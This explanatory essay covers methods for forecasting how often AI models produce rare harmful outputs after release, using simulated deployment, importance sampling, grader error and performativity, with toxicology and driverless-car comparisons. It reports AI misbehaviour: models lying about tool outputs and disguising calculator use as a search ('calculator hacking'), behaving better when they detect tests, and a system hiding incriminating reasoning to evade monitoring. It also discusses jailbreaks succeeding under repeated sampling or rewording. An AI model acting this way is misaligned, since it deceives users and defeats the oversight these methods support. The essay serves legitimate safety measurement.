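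The same instructions can be worded in many ways, so in a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query and checked for a key term instead of a particular sentence. When some deployment query had a p above 50% but no evaluation query did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. This is perhaps the most encouraging result for a developer, because standard testing would have missed these cases.

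In all these experiments, the "deployment" queries came from the same source as the evaluation queries. The researchers did not test a change in the kind of query, or attackers who adjust their attempts based on what works. They also tested increases of no more than a thousandfold, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would cost too much. They think the method could extend to such deployments, since a billion queries is only slightly further along a logarithmic scale. But the two rules in the invented example agree at 1,000 queries and are 98 percentage points apart after two more steps on that scale, so a short distance on it gives little assurance that a forecast will hold.

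### A kind of query that the test missed

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the same method on toxic prompts that real users had sent to ChatGPT, taken from the public WildChat collection. They measured the probability that an AI system would begin its reply with an offensive word. They tested eleven systems from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the forecast was too low for all of them.

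The forecast's error has several parts. One is noise from which queries the evaluation happened to include. With the usual way of assigning shares to the top scores, this noise tends to make the forecast too high. Another part arises if the true relationship bends away from the straight line the forecast assumes, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The most worrying part arises when deployment contains a rare kind of query that the evaluation missed.

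Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an obscure jailbreak that works half the time. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query. In that case, its ten highest scores would be the same whether or not the jailbreak existed, so no method of fitting a line to them could reveal it. Yet a deployment of 100,000 queries should contain about ten that use the jailbreak, producing about five harmful answers. The queries in the original experiments varied much less, because one AI system wrote all the queries about a given substance from one set of instructions. This is probably partly why the method did better there.

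The direction of the error can depend on the size of the evaluation. In another WildChat experiment with offensive words, the deployment was always ten times as large as the evaluation. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. An analyst therefore can't assume that a method that overestimated last time will do so again.

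A log can closely resemble future traffic overall and still differ greatly from it in the worst cases. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, in a large enough deployment, two common measures of the difference between sets of queries can be arbitrarily small while the worst cases are arbitrarily far apart. In their construction, about two queries in a deployment of any size come from a far more dangerous group. Among a billion queries, those two would have almost no effect on any average but would determine the maximum.

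An assumption about the dangerous queries themselves is more useful. The analyst might assume that the share of queries scoring above any high threshold is at most ten times as large in deployment as in the evaluation. She can allow for this by forecasting for ten times as many queries. Under the paper's rule, this would raise the estimate in the invented example from 1.7% to 6.5%. The analyst can't tell from the evaluation data whether ten is the right multiple, but other people can see the number and dispute it.

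Schwarzer and Niekum's own solution is to change the AI system to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small evaluation and a large deployment, then trained the system to reduce the difference between the forecast and the deployment's highest scores. On new tasks in two artificial settings, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60. A gentler version cut it by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts. The training needs examples of the rare queries, so it does not help with kinds of query that nobody has thought of. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a system trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaving the harmful part until later in its reply.

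### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Finding p for each query can itself be expensive, since an analyst may have to ask the same question tens of thousands of times to see a few harmful answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of tries with a technique called importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the AI system by partly removing a pattern in its internal activity that is associated with refusing. They ask the copy the question k times and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the real system was to give it:

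estimated p = (1/k) × sum over harmful answers of (probability under the real system / probability under the unsafe copy).

Suppose the copy gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and each such answer is 1,000 times less likely from the real system. In 1,000 tries, about 100 answers are harmful, each with a weight of 0.001. The weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 tries gives an estimated rate of 0.0001, or one in 10,000. The estimate is right on average if the copy can produce every harmful answer the real system can. But if the copy hardly ever produces one type of harmful answer, a few hundred tries will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

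In tests on small open-weight systems, this method matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The ordinary estimates came from 10,000 answers per query, so they could not measure probabilities far below one in 10,000. The method sometimes gives values like one in 200 billion, which nobody has checked.

Angell and colleagues also found that systems which almost always refuse harmful requests can still comply if asked often enough. They tested 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When each system gave only its most likely answer, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

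Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their detector makes mistakes, and these percentages are sensitive to false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer for about 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. The false-alarm rate can't have been that high for every system, because the detector flagged an answer for only 18% of requests for Olmo 3 7B, another of the five systems tested. But it could be higher for systems that write longer refusals.

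Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to comply with a request. Angell and colleagues had another AI system, Grok 3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of complying rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording. If users prefer that wording, an estimate based on the original would be far too low, even if it was accurate for the original.

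The harm rate in a deployment also depends on how often users send each query, and importance sampling doesn't help with that. Angell and colleagues tested whether estimates from one set of queries could predict the risk on another. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to an evaluation set and the rest to a deployment set. If F is the share of evaluation queries whose p is below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n deployment queries exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. The predictions were good, but with 25 rewordings of each request, almost certainly every request appeared in both sets. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the risk from new wordings of familiar requests, but leaves open whether it can do so for new kinds of request. The researchers leave sampling from realistic user queries to future work.

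Rare answers may also come about differently from common ones. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) looked for stories with extreme readability scores from a tiny story-writing language model. It found highly repetitive text that no person would write, and suggests that the model falls back on simple patterns in unfamiliar territory. If that is typical, ordinary answers are a poor guide to what the rarest ones look like.

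The best method can depend on the purpose of the estimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimated how often small language models would rank a given word fragment first, with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Its new method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, nine successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, have a combined probability of one in a billion. An older method recombines parts of the network's internal activity as if they were independent, and tends to overestimate. The new method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally, but the older one could score better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily.

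Parulekar and Liu conclude that a cautious safety auditor might prefer the method that overestimates. Schwarzer and Niekum object that the amount of overestimation varies with the shape of the tail, so it isn't a dependable safety margin. They seem right, and an auditor who wants a margin can instead add one openly to the most accurate forecast available.

### Tumours at low doses

Toxicologists have had a similar problem for much longer. To test whether a chemical causes cancer, they give animals large doses, because at the doses people usually encounter, any affordable number of animals would probably develop no extra tumours. They then fit a curve to the results and extend it down to those lower doses.

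Suppose a chemical causes tumours in 50% of mice at a dose of 100 and 10% at a dose of 25. Three standard curves can each fit both points exactly: the logit, the Weibull and the probit, which uses a bell curve on the logarithm of the dose.

| Dose | Probit | Logit | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26% | 25% | 24% |
| 1 | 1 in 97,000 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 750 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 12 billion | 1 in 57,000 | 1 in 17,000 |

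At a dose of 50, the predictions are too close to tell apart by testing a group of 100 mice, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points. At a dose of 0.1, the lowest and highest predictions differ by a factor of nearly 700,000. The probit gives by far the lowest risk because the tail of a bell curve falls off quickly. The log-normal forecast for AI systems also relies on a bell curve, and it was usually too low.

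Testing more animals at lower doses should narrow the disagreement. A usual test has about 50 animals per group, too few to measure a tumour rate of 1%. In the 1970s, America's National Center for Toxicological Research fed a known carcinogen, 2-acetylaminofluorene (2-AAF), to about 24,000 mice to find the dose that causes tumours in 1% of animals. *Extrapolation from Long Term Low Dose Animal Studies* (Cranmer, 1981) discusses this experiment, which became known as the ED01 study.

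The study did show that liver tumours increased roughly in proportion to the dose, while bladder tumours stayed close to their normal rate at low doses and then rose steeply. A single curve could not describe the chemical's effect even within one strain of mouse. Cancer risk guidelines from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) include a graph in which the curves for bladder and liver cancers cross between the 10% and 1% levels. An analyst who ranked the two risks at high doses would therefore get the order wrong at low doses.

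The risk of a tumour at a given dose also depends on the age at which researchers look for it, so a target quantity that specifies only the dose is incomplete. Farmer, Kodell and colleagues (1980), in *Dose and time responses models for the incidence of bladder and liver*, fitted separate probit curves for different periods of the study, using both mice that researchers had killed on schedule and mice that had died or become gravely ill.

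Even with data from 24,000 mice, experts disagreed about how to extrapolate. A Society of Toxicology task force re-examined the data and rejected the straight-line method that the centre had recommended for low doses. It also suspected that 2-AAF could protect mice against bladder tumours, presumably at low doses, since high doses clearly caused them. Defenders of the centre's analysis replied that this suspicion came from an unsuitable model, which predicted too many bladder tumours in mice given no 2-AAF.

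The ED01 study could not settle the risks regulators most wanted to know about, which are often around one in a million. It was designed to measure a risk of 1%, which is 10,000 times higher. By the rule of three, 3 million mice would have to stay free of tumours at a single dose to show that the risk was below one in a million, and this assumes that untreated mice never get the tumour. Britain's Food Standards Agency has reviewed ED01 along with similar "mega-studies" in rats and trout. One later trout study used 40,800 fish to look for one extra liver tumour per thousand, a risk still a thousand times higher than one in a million.

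A perfect curve for mice would still not give the risk for people. Gold, Manley and Ames point out that predicting human cancer from these tests requires extrapolating from rodents to humans as well as from nearly toxic doses to low ones. Even among rats, mice and hamsters, a chemical that causes cancer in one species does so in another only about 75% of the time, and chance alone would give about 50%.

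## Does a rate measured on one AI system predict the next?

When AI developers use the logs of one system to forecast how often its successor will cause harm, they assume that the two systems behave in much the same way. Toxicologists make a similar assumption when they extrapolate a chemical's effects from mice to people. Unlike toxicologists, developers can test the new system before the public is exposed to it, but they can't observe how the public uses it until after its release.

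The harm rate of a new system, X, depends on the mix of contexts it will encounter and on how often it replies harmfully in each, just as Claude's overall rate depended on what people were using it for. A context is everything available to the system when it replies, including the conversation so far and any tools it can use. The developer can estimate the rate in each context by running X on examples, but has to take the mix of contexts from the traffic of the old system, Y. Any forecast from old logs therefore assumes that X will receive requests like those Y received, and that the test environment resembles the real one.

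### Replaying old conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI checked forecasts of this kind against what happened after release. They used ChatGPT conversations with four of OpenAI's reasoning systems: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, they took people's conversations with GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Graders built on GPT-5 checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share flagged was the forecast. After the release, the researchers ran the same graders on GPT-5.4's real replies.

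Eleven of the 20 categories cover disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence. The other nine mostly cover dishonest or evasive conduct, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished a task. The data came from about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, of which 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues excluded employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improvements. They also excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from the coding agent Codex and other companies' software. Someone who wants help with a crime might well choose a temporary chat, so the rates may not hold for the most worrying traffic.

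They compared the forecasts with two simpler ones. One used each rate from the previous release unchanged. The other used rates converted from scores on OpenAI's usual safety test, a set of "challenging prompts" that had made earlier systems misbehave.

### How good were the forecasts?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecast and real rates for 60 combinations of category and release. The two rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate, and the median error was a factor of 1.5.

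A correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every release. Any forecast that gets the rough size of each category right will correlate well with the outcome. Here are six of the GPT-5.4 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Category | Forecast | Previous release | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
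| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |

In the published figures, the forecast and real rates have a correlation of 0.88 across all 20 categories. Using the previous release's rates as the forecast, with no simulation, gives a correlation of 0.87 and about the same median error.

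For their formal test, Williams and colleagues used a score that penalises a forecast more the less probable it made the outcome. If the forecast rate is p and the graders flag K of N real replies,

penalty = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N.

The team planned a strict test and publicly registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They later made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for the simpler forecasts. In the table, p is the chance of an advantage at least as large as the one observed if the simulation had no real advantage.

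| Version | Against "no change" | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| April, outcomes unseen | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| After corrections | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The study therefore does not show that simulation beats assuming no change. The evidence that it beats challenging prompts is also weaker than p = 0.047 suggests, because the only forecasts made before the release did not clearly show this advantage. The researchers say the final figure isn't confirmatory and, to their credit, both corrections counted against their own method.

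The comparison with "no change" depends on very few categories, since the penalty gives most weight to common misbehaviour. Without the category for fabricated facts, the simulation would do better than "no change" on average. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that the grader for that category is known to have lower precision, meaning that more of its flags are false alarms. So the result of the main test may depend on one of the less reliable graders.

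The challenging prompts were also a fairly weak baseline for comparison with the simulation. To convert their scores into rates, the researchers fitted a separate line for each category through only three earlier releases, which hardly constrain it. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the challenging prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

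Simulation did better when rates changed substantially. With GPT-5.4, rates in 11 categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation had smaller errors than predicting "no change" in eight of them. Across three releases, the simulation also predicted the direction of 12 out of 13 such changes in disallowed content, while the challenging prompts predicted seven. Three of the prompts' six failures were ties on extremism, because no release had given an unsafe answer on that topic. Without extremism, the simulation predicted nine out of ten changes and the prompts predicted seven. A developer deciding whether to release a system cares most about large changes, so this is the best argument for the method, although nobody knows in advance which rates will change.

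### The calculator that looked like a search

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the system uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for something. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change in the rate would have given a forecast of 11.0, about a third of the real rate.

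To find out where such errors came from, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations that people had held with GPT-5.4 itself. This lets an analyst split the error in two:

real rate / forecast = (real rate / replayed rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replayed rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / replayed rate on GPT-5.2's conversations).

The first ratio differs from 1 if the test environment is unrealistic. The second differs from 1 if people brought different conversations to the new system. The two effects can cancel. If only half of the misbehaviour appeared in the test environment, and the new conversations produced half as much misbehaviour as the old ones, the forecast would be exactly right.

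The change in conversations mattered less than the researchers had expected. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they ran the replays through different software from that used to serve real users, and say they have since fixed this.

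This is encouraging, because a company can repair its software more easily than it can predict its users. But the researchers measured the effect of the conversations inside the faulty environment. If that environment suppressed almost all calculator hacking, it could also have hidden a difference in how often the conversations prompt it.

OpenAI tries to remove the environment's bias by comparing two simulations. It replayed the same GPT-5.5 conversations with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and predicted, for example, that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. The bias cancels only if it changes both systems' rates by the same factor. The company also compared GPT-5.5's simulated rates with its real ones and found a median error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for dishonest and similar conduct. It saw no calculator hacking in the GPT-5.6 simulation,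 but this is a little hard to interpret after the earlier miss. It could not fairly check its published GPT-5.5 forecasts against the real rates because it had since changed the simulation too much, and a developer that keeps improving its method can easily end up with no record of how well any version works.

### Agents and their tools

A realistic environment is harder to build for agents, because an agent's tools can change things outside the conversation. If a developer lets an unreleased agent delete files on live systems, the test could cause the harm it was meant to forecast. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a report on customer-service agents at the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, describes the usual compromise. Artificial responses replace any tool that could alter records, which leaves side effects and the behaviour of the bank's own systems untested.

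Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge model a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these aids. The judge and the simulator both ran on GPT-5.4, so the judge may have missed flaws that the simulator also missed. Better evidence is that replaying GPT-5.4's coding sessions gave about the same rates of misbehaviour as real use inside OpenAI.

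The environment also has to be realistic enough that the system doesn't detect the test, since it might behave better if it did. Replaying real conversations seems to work well. When asked to sort conversations into tests and real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It correctly labelled almost 100% of conventional tests, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

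### Rates that moved without a new release

For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than between consecutive releases, though the categories that varied most differed more between releases. Some of the weekly variation must be chance. GPT-5.1's 200,000 conversations cover about four weeks, so misbehaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about five times a week, and one week could easily have twice as many cases as another. OpenAI also changed the systems' standing instructions during the deployments, so the system was not entirely the same from week to week.

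Still, the result suggests that stationarity can fail even when the developer releases nothing. Williams and colleagues used conversations from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent ones might have been better.

### Can outsiders use old public chats?

Researchers outside a company can't replay its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum used. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish their chats. Forecasts from 100,000 of these chats differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two releases behaved better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

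The forecasts' average accuracy is surprisingly good for conversations that were two or three years old, but it can hide large misses. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion article on the same method, reports that 95% of WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about eleven of the real rate, with a correlation of 0.65. For the six categories most closely linked to work with tools, the unadjusted errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat provides little evidence about these categories, since about two-thirds of the sampled chats contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a greeting.

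Outsiders usually can't see a system's private reasoning either, and the graders use it to judge whether the system was being deceptive. Without the reasoning, the average error in those categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the increase could be due to chance.

Measuring the size of the errors still required the private logs. An auditor who applies WildChat to another company's system has to assume the errors would be about as large there. OpenAI's results don't establish this, because the people in WildChat were using OpenAI's own older systems.

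### One grader for the forecast and the outcome

The same graders produced the forecasts and the "real" rates. This makes the comparison consistent, but it hides any error the graders make in both places. Suppose a grader catches only one in five harmful replies and raises no false alarms. If the true rate is 50 per 100,000 both in the simulation and after release, the forecast and the measured rate will both be 10 per 100,000, so the forecast will look perfect even though it is a fifth of the true rate.

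False alarms can also make a bad forecast look accurate. Suppose the grader catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 30 per 100,000 harmless ones. If the true rate is 2 per 100,000 in the simulation and 10 per 100,000 after release, the grader flags about 32 and 39 per 100,000. The forecast then appears to be off by a factor of 1.2, when it is off by a factor of five. Williams and colleagues say that their rates describe what the graders flag. To estimate the rate of actual harm, they would need people to label samples of both the simulated and the real replies, and then correct each rate as described earlier for detectors.

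The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar gap. The researchers audited 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, found no new kinds, and concluded that none had a rate above about 0.003%. That figure assumes that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times, and that there are at most ten new kinds to find. If detection took 100 appearances, the limit would be about 0.018%, six times as high. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity covers only calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about and that the audit would have caught in a simulation of GPT-5.1.

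A grader made by one of the companies being compared may also bias the comparison. Sheahan and Carroll had an OpenAI system judge WildChat replies from 15 systems made by four companies, and acknowledge that it may have been "marking its own homework". They got nearly the same ranking with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI system. Stronger support for the ranking, though not for the rates themselves, comes from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing AI systems in invented conversations. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 across the 11 systems that both covered.

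### What old conversations do not contain

The four systems in the study were closely related and belonged to the same product. Williams and colleagues warn that their results provide little evidence about a release with a major new ability. If a new system can work unattended overnight, for example, its predecessor's log will contain few requests for that kind of work, and replaying the log will not add more.

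OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure harms less common than one in 200,000 messages. The researchers suggest sampling dangerous conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling, as in the methods for harms too rare to have been observed. This would not help if only the new system's abilities made the harm possible.

The graders also depend on systems reasoning openly, which became a more pressing problem with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, the flags would halve with no change in conduct. Astra did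 better on other safety tests, and OpenAI's evidence that it can evade monitoring comes mostly from tests that instructed it to do so. Astra's conduct has therefore probably improved, but the improvement may well be smaller than the drop in flags.

### When the release changes the requests

A new AI system can itself change what users ask for. People who find that it gives good medical advice will bring it more medical questions, and people who find a way round its safeguards will use it again. Machine learning researchers call this performativity. *Performative Prediction* (2020), the paper that set out the theory, gives the example of a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Under a different scoring method, the same person might get a low-interest loan and repay it. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting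 from Predictions* (2022) points out that this effect makes it hard to use historical data to predict what will happen under a method the bank has not yet used.

The theory of performative prediction replaces a fixed distribution of data with a *distribution map*. A recent survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), uses D(θ) for the distribution that people produce once a system with settings θ is in use. Forecasting a new system's harm rate requires D at the new settings, but the old system's logs only show D at the old settings, however many conversations they contain. Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique.

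An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 messages is an attempted jailbreak by someone who thought of it independently, and that every successful attempt inspires 1.5 more attempts the following week, because people share what works. If s is the chance that an attempt succeeds,

attempts next week = 1 + 1.5 × s × attempts this week,

in attempts per 100,000 messages. When 1.5 × s is below 1, they settle at 1 / (1 − 1.5s). If the old system gives way 10% of the time, its log shows about 1.2 attempts per 100,000 messages. Suppose the new one gives way 60% of the time. Replaying the old log predicts 1.2 × 0.6, or about 0.7 harmful replies per 100,000. But the success of the attempts attracts more of them until there are 10 per 100,000 messages, of which six succeed. The forecast is more than eight times too low, although its estimate of the new system's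 behaviour is exactly right.

A check soon after release could also miss most of the rise. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's rates from the 7th to the 21st day after its release. In the invented example, the average over those two weeks would be about 1.5 harmful replies per 100,000, a quarter of the eventual rate. Williams and colleagues' finding that changed conversations caused errors of at most a factor of 2.5 is therefore good evidence about the first three weeks of an ordinary release, but weaker evidence about the period after people have learned what a system can do.

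Adaptation can also happen within a conversation. The simulation replaces only one reply, so everything before it comes from a conversation with the old system. If the new system is slightly more willing to agree with a deluded user, the difference could build up over 50 replies, and the old log would contain no such conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several replies did not meaningfully improve the forecasts, possibly because most of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour show up in a single reply.

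Attackers adapt on purpose, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* treats adversarial attacks as a case of performativity, since an attacker changes the input to get a different result. OpenAI tests its systems against a fixed set of jailbreaks and against automated attackers that adjust their approach after each answer. Jailbreaks designed for older systems work best on those systems, so a low success rate against a new one could just mean that nobody has adapted them yet. OpenAI partly allows for this by drawing half of the fixed set from an attacker it did not use in training. Astra also did better than its predecessors against the adaptive attackers. That result is more relevant to what happens after release, though real attackers have longer to try and can learn from each other.

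*Performative Prediction* notes that the usual response to shifting data is to retrain often on newer data. Replaying the latest conversations applies the same idea to forecasts, and it reduces the lag but doesn't remove it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which a system changes its surroundings, which then supply the data for the next version. In such a cycle, the forecast for each release always rests on people's reactions to the previous one.

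The forecast can also influence the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), an overview of the field, distinguishes predictions that fulfil themselves from predictions that negate themselves. A developer that forecasts a high harm rate may fix the system or cancel its release, and then nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. The remaining releases can make a good method look too optimistic. Suppose two candidate systems both have a true rate of 20 per 100,000, and the simulation estimates 13 for one and 30 for the other. The developer releases the one that looks safer and then observes 20. The developer chose the system whose rate was underestimated, even though the simulation was no more likely to underestimate than to overestimate.

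A developer could measure some of these reactions by giving the new system to a random tenth of its users and comparing their requests with everyone else's. The trial would show how individuals change their requests, but it would probably understate the spread of jailbreaks, because a trick that works for only a tenth of users is less worth sharing.

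## Why does the safety record of driverless cars depend on the comparison?

Driverless cars probably have the best safety data of any deployed AI system, because their operators count miles and must report crashes. In June 2021, NHTSA, America's road safety regulator, issued the order requiring these reports, according to Espeland's *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (2026). No national rule requires operators to publish their mileage, but Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, does so voluntarily. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five urban areas with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers.

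The 0.67 is a count of crashes divided by a count of miles. The 3.77 is an estimate of how often people would have crashed if they had driven the same trips, which nobody can observe:

reduction = 1 − (driverless crash rate / estimated human crash rate on the same trips).

Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from police records and official estimates of traffic, then adjusts it to resemble its own driving. No group of human drivers was "traveling identical routes", although Quartz (2026) wrote that they were.

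Waymo's researchers published the first large comparisons. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues (2024) found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. Over 56.7 million miles, the same team found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury and 96% fewer at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

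The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, has since done its own study. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covered 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. The three researchers are more independent of Waymo than Kusano's team, but not fully independent. They used Waymo's mileage figures, two of them wrote a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers, and Waymo's website lists the institute's chief research officer among its research partners.

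### Which crashes count

Until June 2025, operators had to report almost any contact. One report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. People seldom call the police about such things, so Teoh and colleagues read each report and asked whether a reasonable person would have done so. Their answers make an enormous difference to the comparison with the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles:

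| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Definitely or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Definitely reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The published 68% has a 95% interval of 60% to 75%, which allows for chance but not for errors in how the researchers rated the reports. They tried to be cautious by including the "possibly reportable" cases. They also checked their ratings against mentions of the police, which appeared in 68% of the reports they had rated definitely reportable and 16% of those they had rated not reportable. But the second group is large enough that 16% of it is about 92 crashes. Across all operators, about 180 reports mentioned the police, more than the 159 that the researchers counted as reportable. Police can attend a crash without filing a report,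 so this doesn't prove that the researchers counted too few, but it casts some doubt on their belief that they counted too many.

Waymo's researchers instead adjust the count of human drivers' crashes upward. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so the true number would be 1/0.68, or about 1.47, times the recorded one. Without this adjustment, the human rate of 3.77 would be about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The correction is larger for crashes that only damage property, of which about 60% go unreported. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which may understate its advantage there. It also acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit the cities where it operates.

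A less obvious mistake is to compare a rate of crashes with a rate of crashed vehicles. When two human drivers collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles. America had 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, which gives 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's rate counts Waymo vehicles in crashes, so it should be compared with the figure of 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad relative to human drivers.

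### Where and when people drive

Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways from the human data because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them in the years studied. Freeways accounted for 22% of human crashes but usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would lower the human crash rate. If freeways carried 40% of the miles, for example, the human rate would fall by about 23%, and Waymo's reduction relative to it would shrink from 68% to 59%.

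The choice of area matters more. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's estimate is 6.71, over five times as high. Unreported crashes account for a factor of 1.47. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its taxis mostly drive. Crashes are more frequent there, so this weighting favours Waymo, but it seems right if the aim is to compare the same trips.

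The two studies still find fairly similar reductions in San Francisco, 76% and 90%, because they also count Waymo's injury crashes differently. Dividing Waymo's 0.67 by Teoh and colleagues' 1.27 would give a reduction of only 47%, even though both published figures are reasonable within their own studies.

The weighting of cities matters little. Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles in Teoh and colleagues' total but only 10% of Waymo's miles. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there changes the 68% to 67%.

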